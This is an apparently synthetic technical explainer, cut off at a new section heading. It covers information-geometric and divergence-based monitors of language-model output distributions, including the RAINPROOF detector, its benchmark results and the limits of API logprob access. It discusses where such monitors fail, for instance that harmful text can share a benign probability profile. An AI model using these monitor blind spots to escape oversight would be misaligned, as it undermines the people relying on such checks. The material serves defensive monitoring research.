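# Detecting anomalous generation in language models with information geometry and divergence measures

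## Next-token distributions and how to measure the distance between them

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. It shows things the chosen token alone does not, such as how close the second most probable token was to the first and how many continuations were plausible. Several research groups have built monitors that watch these distributions during generation and raise an alarm when they look unusual. Some are meant to detect invented facts, and others are meant to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data or a model that its provider has replaced without announcing it.

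Information theory defines entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is, and divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. Information geometry treats distributions as points on a curved surface and measures distances along it. Hotelling suggested this kind of distance in 1930 and Rao set it out in 1945, as Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023) recount in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*.

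A distributional monitor scores a model's next-token probabilities without interpreting the text. A content-based check, such as a safety classifier, a fact-checker or a second model acting as judge, evaluates the text itself.

### From logits to a sequence of distributions

The last layer of the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so that the outcome is positive and sums to one. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the sampling is:

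P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.12 and 1.05, and the probabilities are about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Halving the temperature sharpens the probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and doubling it flattens them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, which causes problems later.

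*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs as the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature T = 1. Raising the temperature therefore does not change the logprobs at a given step, though any different tokens it produces will change the context for later steps.

Once the model has drawn a token, it appends the token to the context and computes a fresh distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, writes as

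P(w) = Πₜ P(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎)

where w₍<ₜ₎ stands for everything before position t. A 500-token answer leaves 500 distributions behind it, each conditional on all the earlier tokens. They are not independent measurements. If the model invents a name early on, that name becomes part of the context, and the model may well continue from it with complete confidence.

Few monitors keep the whole sequence of next-token distributions. *Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) either scores the distribution at every step and averages the scores, or averages the distributions and scores the result. Averaging takes little compute, but one bad token in a long, otherwise ordinary answer barely changes the average.

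### What counts as normal

The word "anomalous" covers several quite different failures, and no single yardstick fits them all.

| What has gone wrong | What a monitor can use as "normal" |
|---|---|
| The input is unlike the training data | Distributions from ordinary inputs or, if nobody has collected any, the uniform distribution |
| The model states something false | Entropies or logprobs typical of answers that someone has checked |
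| The model is stuck in a loop | The previous steps of the same generation |
| The provider has changed the model | Earlier outputs of the same model on the same prompt |
| The text is harmful | Outputs that people have judged acceptable |

The uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, serves as a fixed reference point rather than an example of normal output, since no working language model produces anything like it. Distance from it measures how confident the model is. Whether high or low confidence is suspicious is a separate decision.

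A calibration set, a collection of outputs from ordinary use, describes the application much better. However, it becomes outdated if users start asking about something else, and the monitor may then flag the change of subject. Comparing each step with the one before needs no collected data, but the next-token distribution varies widely from step to step even in ordinary language. The next word after "the United States of" is nearly certain, while the first word of a new sentence could be almost anything.

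The comparison is cleaner when checking whether a model has changed, because the auditor can hold the prompt fixed. Even so, Chauvin and colleagues found that the logprobs from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fluctuated around their averages over two weeks of requests containing only the letter "x". Other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different hardware. The auditor therefore has to treat distributions as the same if they differ only by this noise.

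This approach is least suited to harmful text, because harm depends on what the words mean to a reader, and the formulas below don't account for meaning. A model could in principle write dangerous instructions with the same probability profile as a cake recipe.

### Entropy and the divergences

Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The toy distribution p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.80 nats, and the maximum for three tokens is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats.

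The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. It is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation under the first of them:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Let p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.1079 to KL(p‖q), the second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811, and the third contributes 0, so the total is about 0.0268 nats. The total is never negative, even though individual terms can be. KL(q‖p) is about 0.0291 nats. The two values differ because the first weights the log ratios by p and the second by q, so anyone who builds a monitor on KL has to choose a direction.

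*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) expresses entropy in terms of KL divergence as H(p) = ln n − KL(p‖u), where n is the number of outcomes and u is the uniform distribution. A monitor that thresholds entropy therefore uses the uniform distribution as a reference, even if it is described as needing none.

The same authors survey a wider family, the Rényi divergences, with a parameter α called the order:

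D_α(p‖q) = (1 / (α − 1)) ln Σᵢ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α)

KL divergence is the limit as α tends to 1. The order-α divergence never decreases as α grows. For the toy pair, it is 0.0140 at α = ½, 0.0268 at α = 1 and 0.0488 at α = 2. Higher orders give more weight to tokens that are far more probable under p than under q, and as α tends to infinity, only the largest ratio pᵢ/qᵢ matters. The divergence is symmetric in p and q only at α = ½.

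Jensen–Shannon divergence gets its symmetry another way, by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint gives every token at least half the probability that p or q gives it, so neither the log ratios nor JS can exceed ln 2. For the toy pair, JS is about 0.0070.

### The Fisher–Rao distance

The geometric approach starts from tiny changes. If a token has probability 0.5 and a modification of the model moves that by 0.001, nobody will notice without an enormous sample. The same shift at a token with probability 0.01 is easier to spot. The Fisher information metric builds this in by dividing each squared change by the probability at which it happens:

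ds² = Σᵢ dpᵢ² / pᵢ

Here the dpᵢ are small changes that sum to zero, and ds is the length of the step. The shift of 0.001 contributes fifty times as much to ds² at probability 0.01 as it does at 0.5. (In general the metric is the expected product of derivatives of the log-likelihood. The formula above is what that definition gives for a categorical distribution, one over a finite list of outcomes.)

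The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them, with each small step measured this way. That path is hard to find for most families of distributions, but categorical distributions are an exception. Miyamoto and colleagues give the full argument.

Replace each probability by twice its square root: xᵢ = 2√pᵢ. Then dxᵢ = dpᵢ/√pᵢ, and squaring and adding gives

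Σᵢ dxᵢ² = Σᵢ dpᵢ² / pᵢ = ds²

So in the new coordinates Fisher length is ordinary straight-line length. The probabilities sum to one, which means that Σᵢ xᵢ² = 4, and every distribution sits somewhere on a sphere of radius 2, in the region where no coordinate is negative. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle. If q sits at yᵢ = 2√qᵢ, the cosine of the angle is Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ/4 = Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ). Hence

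d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) )

The sum inside the brackets equals 1 when the distributions coincide and 0 when they have no token in common. Points in this region of the sphere are at most a right angle apart, so d cannot exceed π. Unlike KL, d is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The constant in front is arbitrary. Darrin and colleagues multiply the arccosine by 2/π to put the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so raw values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same constant.

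The Hellinger distance, √(Σᵢ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), is half the length of the chord between the two distributions on the sphere, and the Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the arc between them. For the toy pair, the chord is 0.2363 and the arc is 0.2364.

### Where KL and Fisher–Rao agree, and where they part

For distributions that lie close together, KL and Fisher–Rao are nearly the same measurement. Write qᵢ = pᵢ + δᵢ, where the δᵢ are small and sum to zero. Then

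KL(p‖q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1 + δᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ −Σᵢ δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢ²/pᵢ

using the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. The first sum vanishes. The second is half the squared Fisher length, so KL ≈ d²/2, with an error that shrinks faster than d² does. The other divergences collapse onto the same quantity: by the local result that van Erven and Harremoës give, a Rényi divergence of order α behaves like αd²/2, and Jensen–Shannon behaves like d²/8.

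For the toy pair, the square roots √(0.7 × 0.6), √(0.2 × 0.3) and √(0.1 × 0.1) are 0.6481, 0.2449 and 0.1000, which sum to 0.9930. The arccosine of that sum is 0.118, so d is about 0.236 and d²/2 is about 0.0279. This approximation is about four per cent above the true KL(p‖q) of 0.0268.

The approximation also holds in real models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to the internal activations of 11 models and predicted the resulting KL from the Fisher metric pulled back to those activations. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

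We now let q assign almost no probability to the most likely token under p. We keep p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), shrink the first probability in q step by step, and divide the rest of q between the other two tokens in the ratio 2 to 1, as in p.

| First probability in q | KL(p‖q) | Jensen–Shannon | d | d²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.62 | 0.317 | 1.782 | 1.59 |
| 0.0001 | 5.84 | 0.342 | 1.962 | 1.93 |
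| 0.000001 | 9.06 | 0.342 | 1.980 | 1.96 |

Each hundredfold cut adds 0.7 × ln 100 = 3.22 nats to KL, and this goes on for ever. At exactly zero KL is infinite. Meanwhile d creeps towards 1.98 and would reach π only if p and q had no token in common. (KL in the opposite direction is also well behaved here. It levels off at 1.20.)

A small KL(p‖q) guarantees a small d, because Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) is at least exp(−KL(p‖q)/2) by an inequality in Zhang's paper. However, d can be small even when KL is large, because a token with very low probability under p can make KL large if its probability under q is vastly lower still.

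Whether KL divergence or the Fisher–Rao distance d is better depends on how useful tail probabilities are as evidence. An auditor may want to know when a model suddenly gives a once-likely token a one-in-a-million probability, but d barely changes between one in ten thousand and one in a million. However, rounding and missing data also do the most damage to tail probabilities. One such token can dominate a KL score averaged over a long answer, whereas a single step can never add more than π to a sum of Fisher–Rao distances.

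### What Chentsov's theorem settles

Papers that use the Fisher metric, including those by Miyamoto and colleagues and by Picozzi, often cite a uniqueness theorem by Nikolai Chentsov. The theorem concerns sufficient statistics, which are ways of recoding data that lose no information about which distribution produced it. Renaming the tokens is a trivial example. Merging two tokens also loses no such information if the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every distribution under consideration.

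*Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) gives the version of the theorem for finite data spaces, which covers any fixed vocabulary. In this version, the Fisher information metric is, up to a constant factor, the only metric that is defined on all such models and unchanged by every sufficient statistic. Chentsov worked only with distributions in which every probability is positive, as *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) points out. Softmax meets this condition, but a sampler that sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero does not. The formula for d still works with such a sampler because the map to the sphere extends to distributions with zero probabilities.

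This is a strong reason to use the Fisher metric to measure small changes, but a much weaker reason to prefer Fisher–Rao distance over KL in a detector. The theorem picks out a Riemannian metric, which is a rule for the length of infinitesimal steps, and the expansion above showed that KL yields the same metric. No function that compares two whole distributions is unique in this way. *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices* notes that statistics has many functions, including KL, that never increase when someone processes the data. The table above illustrates the shared invariance. Its second and third tokens are always in the ratio 2 to 1, so merging them into one token would leave every number in the table unchanged, including the KL column.

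Invariance can be a drawback, because a distance that doesn't change when tokens are renamed also ignores what the tokens mean. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "big" and 0.15 each to "huge" and "small". Moving 0.10 from "big" to "huge" produces the same Fisher–Rao distance and the same KL divergence as moving it to "small", even though the first is a change of style and the second reverses the statement.

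Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, tested whether learned detectors of wrong answers improve when they know which token each probability belongs to. LOS-Net received the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, and their own detector, GURI, also received a code identifying each token. Across three open-weight models and three question-answering benchmarks, mean AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one) was 0.721 for LOS-Net and 0.791 for GURI. On GPT-4.1, it was 0.674 for LOS-Net and 0.718 for GURI, though GURI did slightly worse on one of the three benchmarks. The codes were random vectors, so GURI had to learn which tokens mattered. The results show that token identities add useful evidence to the probabilities, but they don't rank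 the distances against one another, because neither detector used a Fisher–Rao score.

Another of Picozzi's results is a better practical argument for the geometry. For ten models with different architectures, Picozzi computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of contexts in a common set, then compared how the models ranked the pairs. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, against 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations. So the distances reflect something that models share, and comparing them across models does not require a common vocabulary. This result does not show whether the distances can identify hallucinations, which would require experiments on hallucinations.

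### From a score to an alarm

A monitor assigns each generation a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real anomalies but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of normal generations that the monitor flags.

Suppose three anomalous answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four normal ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold just below 0.4 catches all three anomalies at a false-positive rate of one in four. A threshold just above 0.7 gives no false positives but catches only one anomaly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the fraction of anomalous-normal pairs in which the anomalous answer scores higher, which here is 10 of 12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

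AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so applying a strictly increasing function to the score does not change it. This complicates claims that Fisher–Rao distance has special merits. The Hellinger distance, the Rényi divergence of order ½ and the Fisher–Rao distance are all functions of the same sum Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), and all of them rise as it falls. If each case yields a single comparison between two distributions, the three measures rank the cases identically and have exactly equal AUROCs. Their AUROCs can differ only when a monitor combines several comparisons, for instance by averaging over steps, because the ranking then depends on the scale of each measure.

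A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 100 answers in 10,000 are wrong, and a detector catches 80 of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. It also flags 495 correct answers, so only about one in seven alarms is correct. Darrin and colleagues assume that no anomalous examples are available, and set the threshold so that at least 80% of the normal data passes. This allows false alarms on up to 20% of normal data, which would be a high rate for a safety filter on a busy service.

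An AUROC also does not carry over from one test set to another. In experiments by Goldshtein and colleagues, LOS-Net scored 0.805 on a small Llama model's answers to HotpotQA questions, but 0.634 on the same model's answers to Natural Questions. AUROC also does not measure the delay before an alarm, which matters for a monitor that runs while the model is still writing. Methods such as CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence for a change, address this delay.

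### How much of the distribution a monitor can see

All the formulas above assume that the monitor has every next-token probability. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can compute these from the logits at each step. Customers of a commercial API usually get less information, and what they get determines which of these measures they can compute.

Some APIs return the logprobs of the few most likely tokens. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, 710 responded, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs on request. Fireworks and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight, and the rest twenty. A monitor can combine all unlisted tokens into one, but this loses some of the entropy. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.05, spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, the loss is about 0.58 nats. A real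 tail is less even, so the loss is smaller. By the data processing inequality, combining the same tokens in two distributions can also reduce the KL or Rényi divergence between them, but never increase it. When a token is on one list and missing from the other, its missing probability is known only to be no higher than the lowest one on the list that omits it, and KL is most sensitive to the exact value in this case.

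This kind of access appears to be shrinking. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent closed models increasingly hide their logprobs, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

A monitor that sees only the generated tokens cannot calculate the entropy of a single step. It can estimate something similar by sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how much they vary. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that a difference in wording, such as "big" versus "huge", doesn't count as variation. Hayes and colleagues estimate that this takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

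These levels are usually called white-box (full access to the model's internals), gray-box (probabilities but no internals) and black-box (text only). *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) both use the terms in roughly this way. However, Darrin and colleagues call their setting black-box although they need the complete softmax output, and Chauvin and colleagues use the same word for a method that needs logprobs. A method described as black-box may therefore be unusable on a model that returns only text.

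Content-based checks do not have this problem. Pinocchio, built by Hayes and colleagues, is a small model that reads a question, any accompanying images, and another model's response, then outputs the probability that the response is correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the seven models that supplied its training data, and averaged 0.814 on responses from thirteen models that were not used in training.

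## RAINPROOF: flagging unfamiliar inputs from a text generator's probabilities

RAINPROOF, first posted by Darrin and colleagues in 2022, was an early direct test of Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores on text generators. It is designed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike a model's training data. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) had already taken a geometric approach to the same problem in *IGEOOD*, but for classifiers, which output one distribution per input instead of one per token.

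A typical unfamiliar input is Catalan text given to a Spanish-to-English translation model. When Darrin and colleagues tried this, the model returned "Bon any nou!" (Happy New Year) unchanged and turned the Catalan for "This is a fish" into a long run of the letter a. They wanted to detect such inputs from the model's probabilities alone, without learning from any examples of Catalan. Their detector, RAINPROOF, has two versions, which define "normal" differently.

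### Distance from the uniform distribution

The first version needs no data. It measures how far each next-token distribution pₜ lies from the uniform distribution u, then averages over the n steps of the response:

a(x) = (1/n) Σₜ D(pₜ‖u)

D is either a Rényi divergence or the Fisher–Rao distance, here scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Rényi divergence and Fisher–Rao distance behave differently when the vocabulary is large. Suppose there are 100,000 tokens and a distribution spreads its probability evenly over k of them. Its Rényi divergence from uniform is ln(100,000/k) for every order α, and its scaled Fisher–Rao distance from uniform is (2/π) arccos √(k/100,000).

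| Equally likely tokens (k) | Rényi divergence from uniform | Scaled Fisher–Rao distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.936 |

Both columns rank the four distributions in the same order, but the Fisher–Rao values cluster near 1, which matters when a monitor averages them. A response with 10 plausible tokens at each of two steps has an average Rényi score of 9.2, as does a response with one plausible token at the first step and 100 at the second. Their Fisher–Rao averages are 0.994 and 0.989 respectively, because the flattest step has more influence on the Fisher–Rao average.

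### Which direction signals an anomaly

A distribution far from uniform is a confident one, so it is not obvious whether a high score should indicate a familiar or an unfamiliar input, and the paper is inconsistent on this. The main text flags high scores because unfamiliar inputs should produce distributions far from "normality", yet it also describes the score as the model's average uncertainty. The appendix defines AUROC as the chance that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so low scores, and therefore flat distributions, would be suspicious. But the false-positive rate in the same appendix treats high scores as alarms.

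The translation results suggest that flat distributions received high Rényi scores. Darrin and colleagues correlated each score with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. The correlation was −0.35 for the Rényi score and +0.30 for the likelihood of the output. If the Rényi score were the raw divergence from uniform, confident translations would tend to have lower BLEU when confidence was measured by the Rényi score, but higher BLEU when it was measured by likelihood. More likely, the researchers reversed the score's sign in the experiments, so that a high score meant uncertainty.

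RAINPROOF reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the Rényi score on medical documents, using a German translation model that normally handles news. But a threshold that flagged 20% of the news flagged only 7% of the medical documents. A score with those two rates can have an AUROC of at most 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.81, so the two experiments must have used different settings or opposite directions, with one treating high scores as anomalous and the other low scores. Opposite directions would make sense if the model was more confident on the medical text than on the news. It did translate the medical text better, with a BLEU of 52.2 against 34.1.

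If that is the explanation, Catalan inputs produce flat distributions and medical German inputs produce sharp ones, so someone who has never seen the anomaly cannot know which to look for. Other generative models have a related problem. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* reproduces an earlier finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that such models consistently assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data.

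### Distance from the nearest familiar response

The second version replaces the uniform distribution with examples. Before deployment, the operator runs the model on a reference set of training inputs and averages the next-token distributions within each response, leaving one distribution per response. When a new input x arrives, the detector averages its response in the same way to get p̄(x), then finds the closest member r of the reference set R:

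a*(x) = min over r in R of D(r‖p̄(x))

Darrin and colleagues call this an information projection. Here the direction is clear, since a large distance from every familiar response is suspicious.

For example, if a two-step response has distributions (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.55, 0.15), their average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the reference set contains (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the scaled Fisher–Rao distances from the average to these are 0.075 and 0.27. The detector keeps the smaller distance, 0.075.

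Unlike the first version, the projection is sensitive to which words the model favours. Shuffling a distribution's probabilities among the tokens changes its distance from a reference response but not its distance from uniform. However, averaging destroys information about individual steps. If a model is certain of one token at the first step and certain of another at the second, the average gives each a probability of one half, and the model appears uncertain. When Darrin and colleagues measured the distance from uniform after averaging, it failed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

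RAINPROOF also presents the projection as easier to interpret, because an operator can look up the nearest reference. The nearest reference for the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria" was the Spanish "La vida no es fácil" (Life isn't easy), which has a similar grammatical structure. For a Catalan sentence about working until ten at night, the nearest was a Spanish idiom about passing off a cat as a hare. An operator would learn little from the second match except that nothing in the reference set was close.

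The uniform score took about 2 milliseconds per input, and averaging the highest probability at each step took 0.1 milliseconds. The projection took 90 milliseconds and must keep its reference set in memory. Enlarging that set beyond about 1,200 responses made little difference to detection.

### The LOFTER benchmark

Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark, LOFTER, to test the detectors on changes of language, subject and conversation style. For language, they gave small translation models from the Helsinki suite, each made for one language pair, text in the wrong language. The Spanish model received Catalan, Portuguese and French, the German model received Dutch and French, and the Dutch model received Afrikaans. For subject, or domain, they kept the language but replaced everyday sentences or news with medical documents and European Parliament proceedings. For conversation style, they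 gave a chatbot fine-tuned on task-focused dialogues phone calls, meetings and scripted scenes, among other things.

The comparison included several standard detectors. Energy uses the sum of the exponentiated logits, which softmax divides out. Mahalanobis distance requires access to the model's internals because it fits a single Gaussian distribution to the encoder's activations on familiar inputs and measures how far a new input's activations lie from the centre. The table gives AUROCs, including those from a later experiment with BLOOMZ, a multilingual model tuned to follow instructions.

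| Detector | Language | Domain | Dialogue | German input to BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fisher–Rao from uniform | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Maximum probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Rényi projection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Fisher–Rao projection | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
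| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The language average combines easy and hard cases. When the German model received Dutch or French, or the Spanish model received French, the Rényi score separated the inputs almost perfectly, but energy also reached 0.97 or 0.98. The new scores' lead came mostly from two closer languages. Rényi and Fisher–Rao both scored 0.91 on Catalan, against 0.77 for energy, and 0.95 on Portuguese, against 0.79. On Afrikaans, Rényi scored 0.87, energy 0.84 and Fisher–Rao 0.83.

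These are good AUROCs for a method that needs no training, but the false alarm rates are high. To catch 95% of the foreign-language inputs, the Rényi score had to flag 25% of ordinary ones. To catch the same share of dialogue inputs, it had to flag 64% of ordinary ones, and even the best detector for dialogue, the Rényi projection, had to flag 52%. When Darrin and colleagues set the threshold to let 99% of ordinary inputs through, the Rényi score caught 34.5% of foreign-language inputs and 5.5% of those from another domain. Fisher–Rao caught slightly more, at 37.0% and 7.2%.

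### What happened on BLOOMZ

The Helsinki models are a favourable test, because it is clear which inputs are foreign to a model that translates only Spanish. BLOOMZ is closer to the general-purpose models that people now use. Darrin and colleagues prompted it to translate sentences into English and tried to detect the German ones, since its developers had not specifically trained it on German.

The Fisher–Rao score's AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. An appendix table gives 0.57 for the same experiment. The main table's pair of values (an AUROC of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 1.00) also appears in the results for a different model, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The detector would be unusable at either AUROC. The uniform Rényi score, at 0.58, was no better than averaging the highest probability.

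The projection did better, scoring 0.71 with Rényi and 0.70 with Fisher–Rao. It beat the Mahalanobis detector even though that detector uses the model's internals. But when the Rényi version was set to catch 95% of the German inputs, it also flagged about 80% of the familiar ones.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. One plausible reason is that a general-purpose model's confidence varies so much between the languages it handles that German falls within the normal range. A reference set can still help in that case because it records which tokens usually receive probability, as well as how concentrated the probability is.

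RAINPROOF's scores also performed poorly on NLLB, a translation model that covers a very large number of languages. Darrin and colleagues labelled its inputs with the wrong source language. The likelihood of the output detected the mislabelled inputs with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the uniform Rényi score and 0.50 for Fisher–Rao. The researchers' explanation is that NLLB covers these languages, so the inputs were mislabelled but not unfamiliar.

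### Unfamiliar inputs and bad outputs

Operators usually care about unfamiliar inputs because they may lead to bad outputs. Darrin and colleagues therefore used the detectors as filters on the translation models, set the thresholds to pass about 80% of ordinary inputs, and measured the BLEU of the remaining translations.

Without a filter, the average was 48.1 overall, with 53.7 on familiar inputs and 30.8 on unfamiliar ones. Filtering raised the overall average to 54.8 with the uniform Rényi score and 54.9 with Fisher–Rao. The filters raised it by withholding inputs, 31.8% of the total for Rényi and 24.9% for Fisher–Rao, without improving any individual translation.

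A perfect OOD detector, one that withheld every unfamiliar input and nothing else, would have left an average of 53.7. Both filters beat that, because they also withheld familiar sentences that the model had translated badly. So the rise in BLEU is partly evidence that they detect poor translations, which is a different skill from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Output likelihood was a much weaker OOD detector, but it raised the average to 55.3 while withholding 25.5% of inputs. (The model behind that baseline had some extra fine-tuning, which may have helped.)

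A model can still produce good output from an unfamiliar input, because what it has learned may carry over. Medical Spanish has the same grammar as everyday Spanish and shares much of its vocabulary. The Spanish model scored a BLEU of 59.4 on medical documents and 59.6 on everyday sentences, but 15.7 on Catalan.

| Input to the Spanish model | BLEU without a filter | Flagged by uniform Rényi score | Flagged by Rényi projection |
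|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Spanish | 59.6 | 18% | 19% |
| Medical Spanish | 59.4 | 20% | 95% |
| Catalan | 15.7 | 82% | 51% |

The projection detected the unfamiliar medical documents very well, but it was a terrible quality filter because it blocked nearly all of the good medical translations and let about half of the Catalan through. A company that has promised never to process medical records would want the 95% result on medical documents, but a company that only wants readable translations would not.

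### Does Fisher–Rao add anything?

Rényi matched or beat Fisher–Rao in every column of the AUROC table. The largest gap is on dialogue, where the Rényi projection scored 0.86 and the Fisher–Rao projection 0.76. This gap must come from a different α or another difference in settings, such as the temperature, rather than from curved geometry itself. At α = ½, the Rényi divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance rank single comparisons identically, so the two projections would pick the same nearest reference and have equal AUROCs.

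The experiments on α support this. For dialogue, the Rényi projection worked best with α close to 0, which gives more influence to the many tokens with tiny probabilities. (At exactly 0, all the divergences would vanish, because softmax gives every token some probability.) Darrin and colleagues conclude that these tokens, the tail of the distribution, carry information about the context. They compared values of α on the benchmark's own dialogue shifts, which an operator with no anomalous examples cannot do, though Fisher–Rao has no such setting to adjust. An API that returns only the top 20 logprobs also hides the tail.

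RAINPROOF recommends α = ½ and a temperature of 2 for the uniform score. With those settings, Rényi and Fisher–Rao can give different rankings only after averaging. The difference between 0.95 and 0.93 is little reason to prefer either, since Fisher–Rao did slightly better at the strict threshold. The evidence is stronger for using the whole distribution instead of only its highest probability, at least for small translation models and closely related languages.

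### Later uses of the same scores

LOFTER's results are dated because its translation models are small and BLOOMZ is from 2022. Later researchers have reused RAINPROOF's scores, but mostly to judge outputs rather than inputs.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tested whether about 30 scores could pick out bad answers from Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. It measured how much average answer quality improves as a system rejects its most uncertain answers, on a scale where 1 is ideal, 0 matches random rejection and negative values are worse than random. Across four question-answering datasets, the uniform Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores averaged −0.16 on Mistral, while mean token entropy averaged 0.43. On Stable LM, Rényi averaged 0.06, Fisher–Rao 0.08 and mean token entropy 0.34.

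The benchmark probably reverses the sign, so this result may not be the decisive failure it appears to be. Its formulas treat divergence from uniform as uncertainty, when it measures confidence. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg* has the same problem. The value it computes rises as the distribution sharpens, although according to its documentation higher values mean more uncertainty. The code is adapted from RAINPROOF's own library, so the confusion may have come from there.

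A side experiment by Vashurin and colleagues fits this explanation. They grouped answers by score and replaced each score with the average quality of its group in a separate calibration set, which can correct a reversed score. This improved the Rényi result by 0.121 and the Fisher–Rao result by 0.125, but left token entropy almost unchanged. A reversed sign can't explain all the results, because on one multiple-choice dataset both scores reached 0.41 with Stable LM despite the apparent reversal, while entropy reached only 0.08. The benchmark needs to be rerun with the sign corrected before anyone can cite it for or against either score.

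*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) uses the two scores in a fairness test of eight language models. Pythia-1B ranks first by Rényi divergence and sixth by Fisher–Rao distance, so the choice of score can change a conclusion considerably. The paper recommends perplexity, a simple function of the average log-probability of the generated tokens, because it is easier to interpret.

Other researchers explicitly use distance from uniform to measure confidence, often calling it self-certainty. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) uses it to choose among several answers to the same question. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies it to individual reasoning steps in Qwen and Llama models, where it matched or beat majority-style voting in several cases with a similar token budget. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards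 Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examines it as a training reward. All three treat sharp distributions as a good sign, the opposite of the rule in RAINPROOF's main text.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes another way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the same model before fine-tuning. A sentence full of rare words has a low likelihood under both, so the ratio of the two likelihoods largely cancels out rarity and leaves the effect of the fine-tuning data.

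## Measuring how sensitive the output is to the model's internal state

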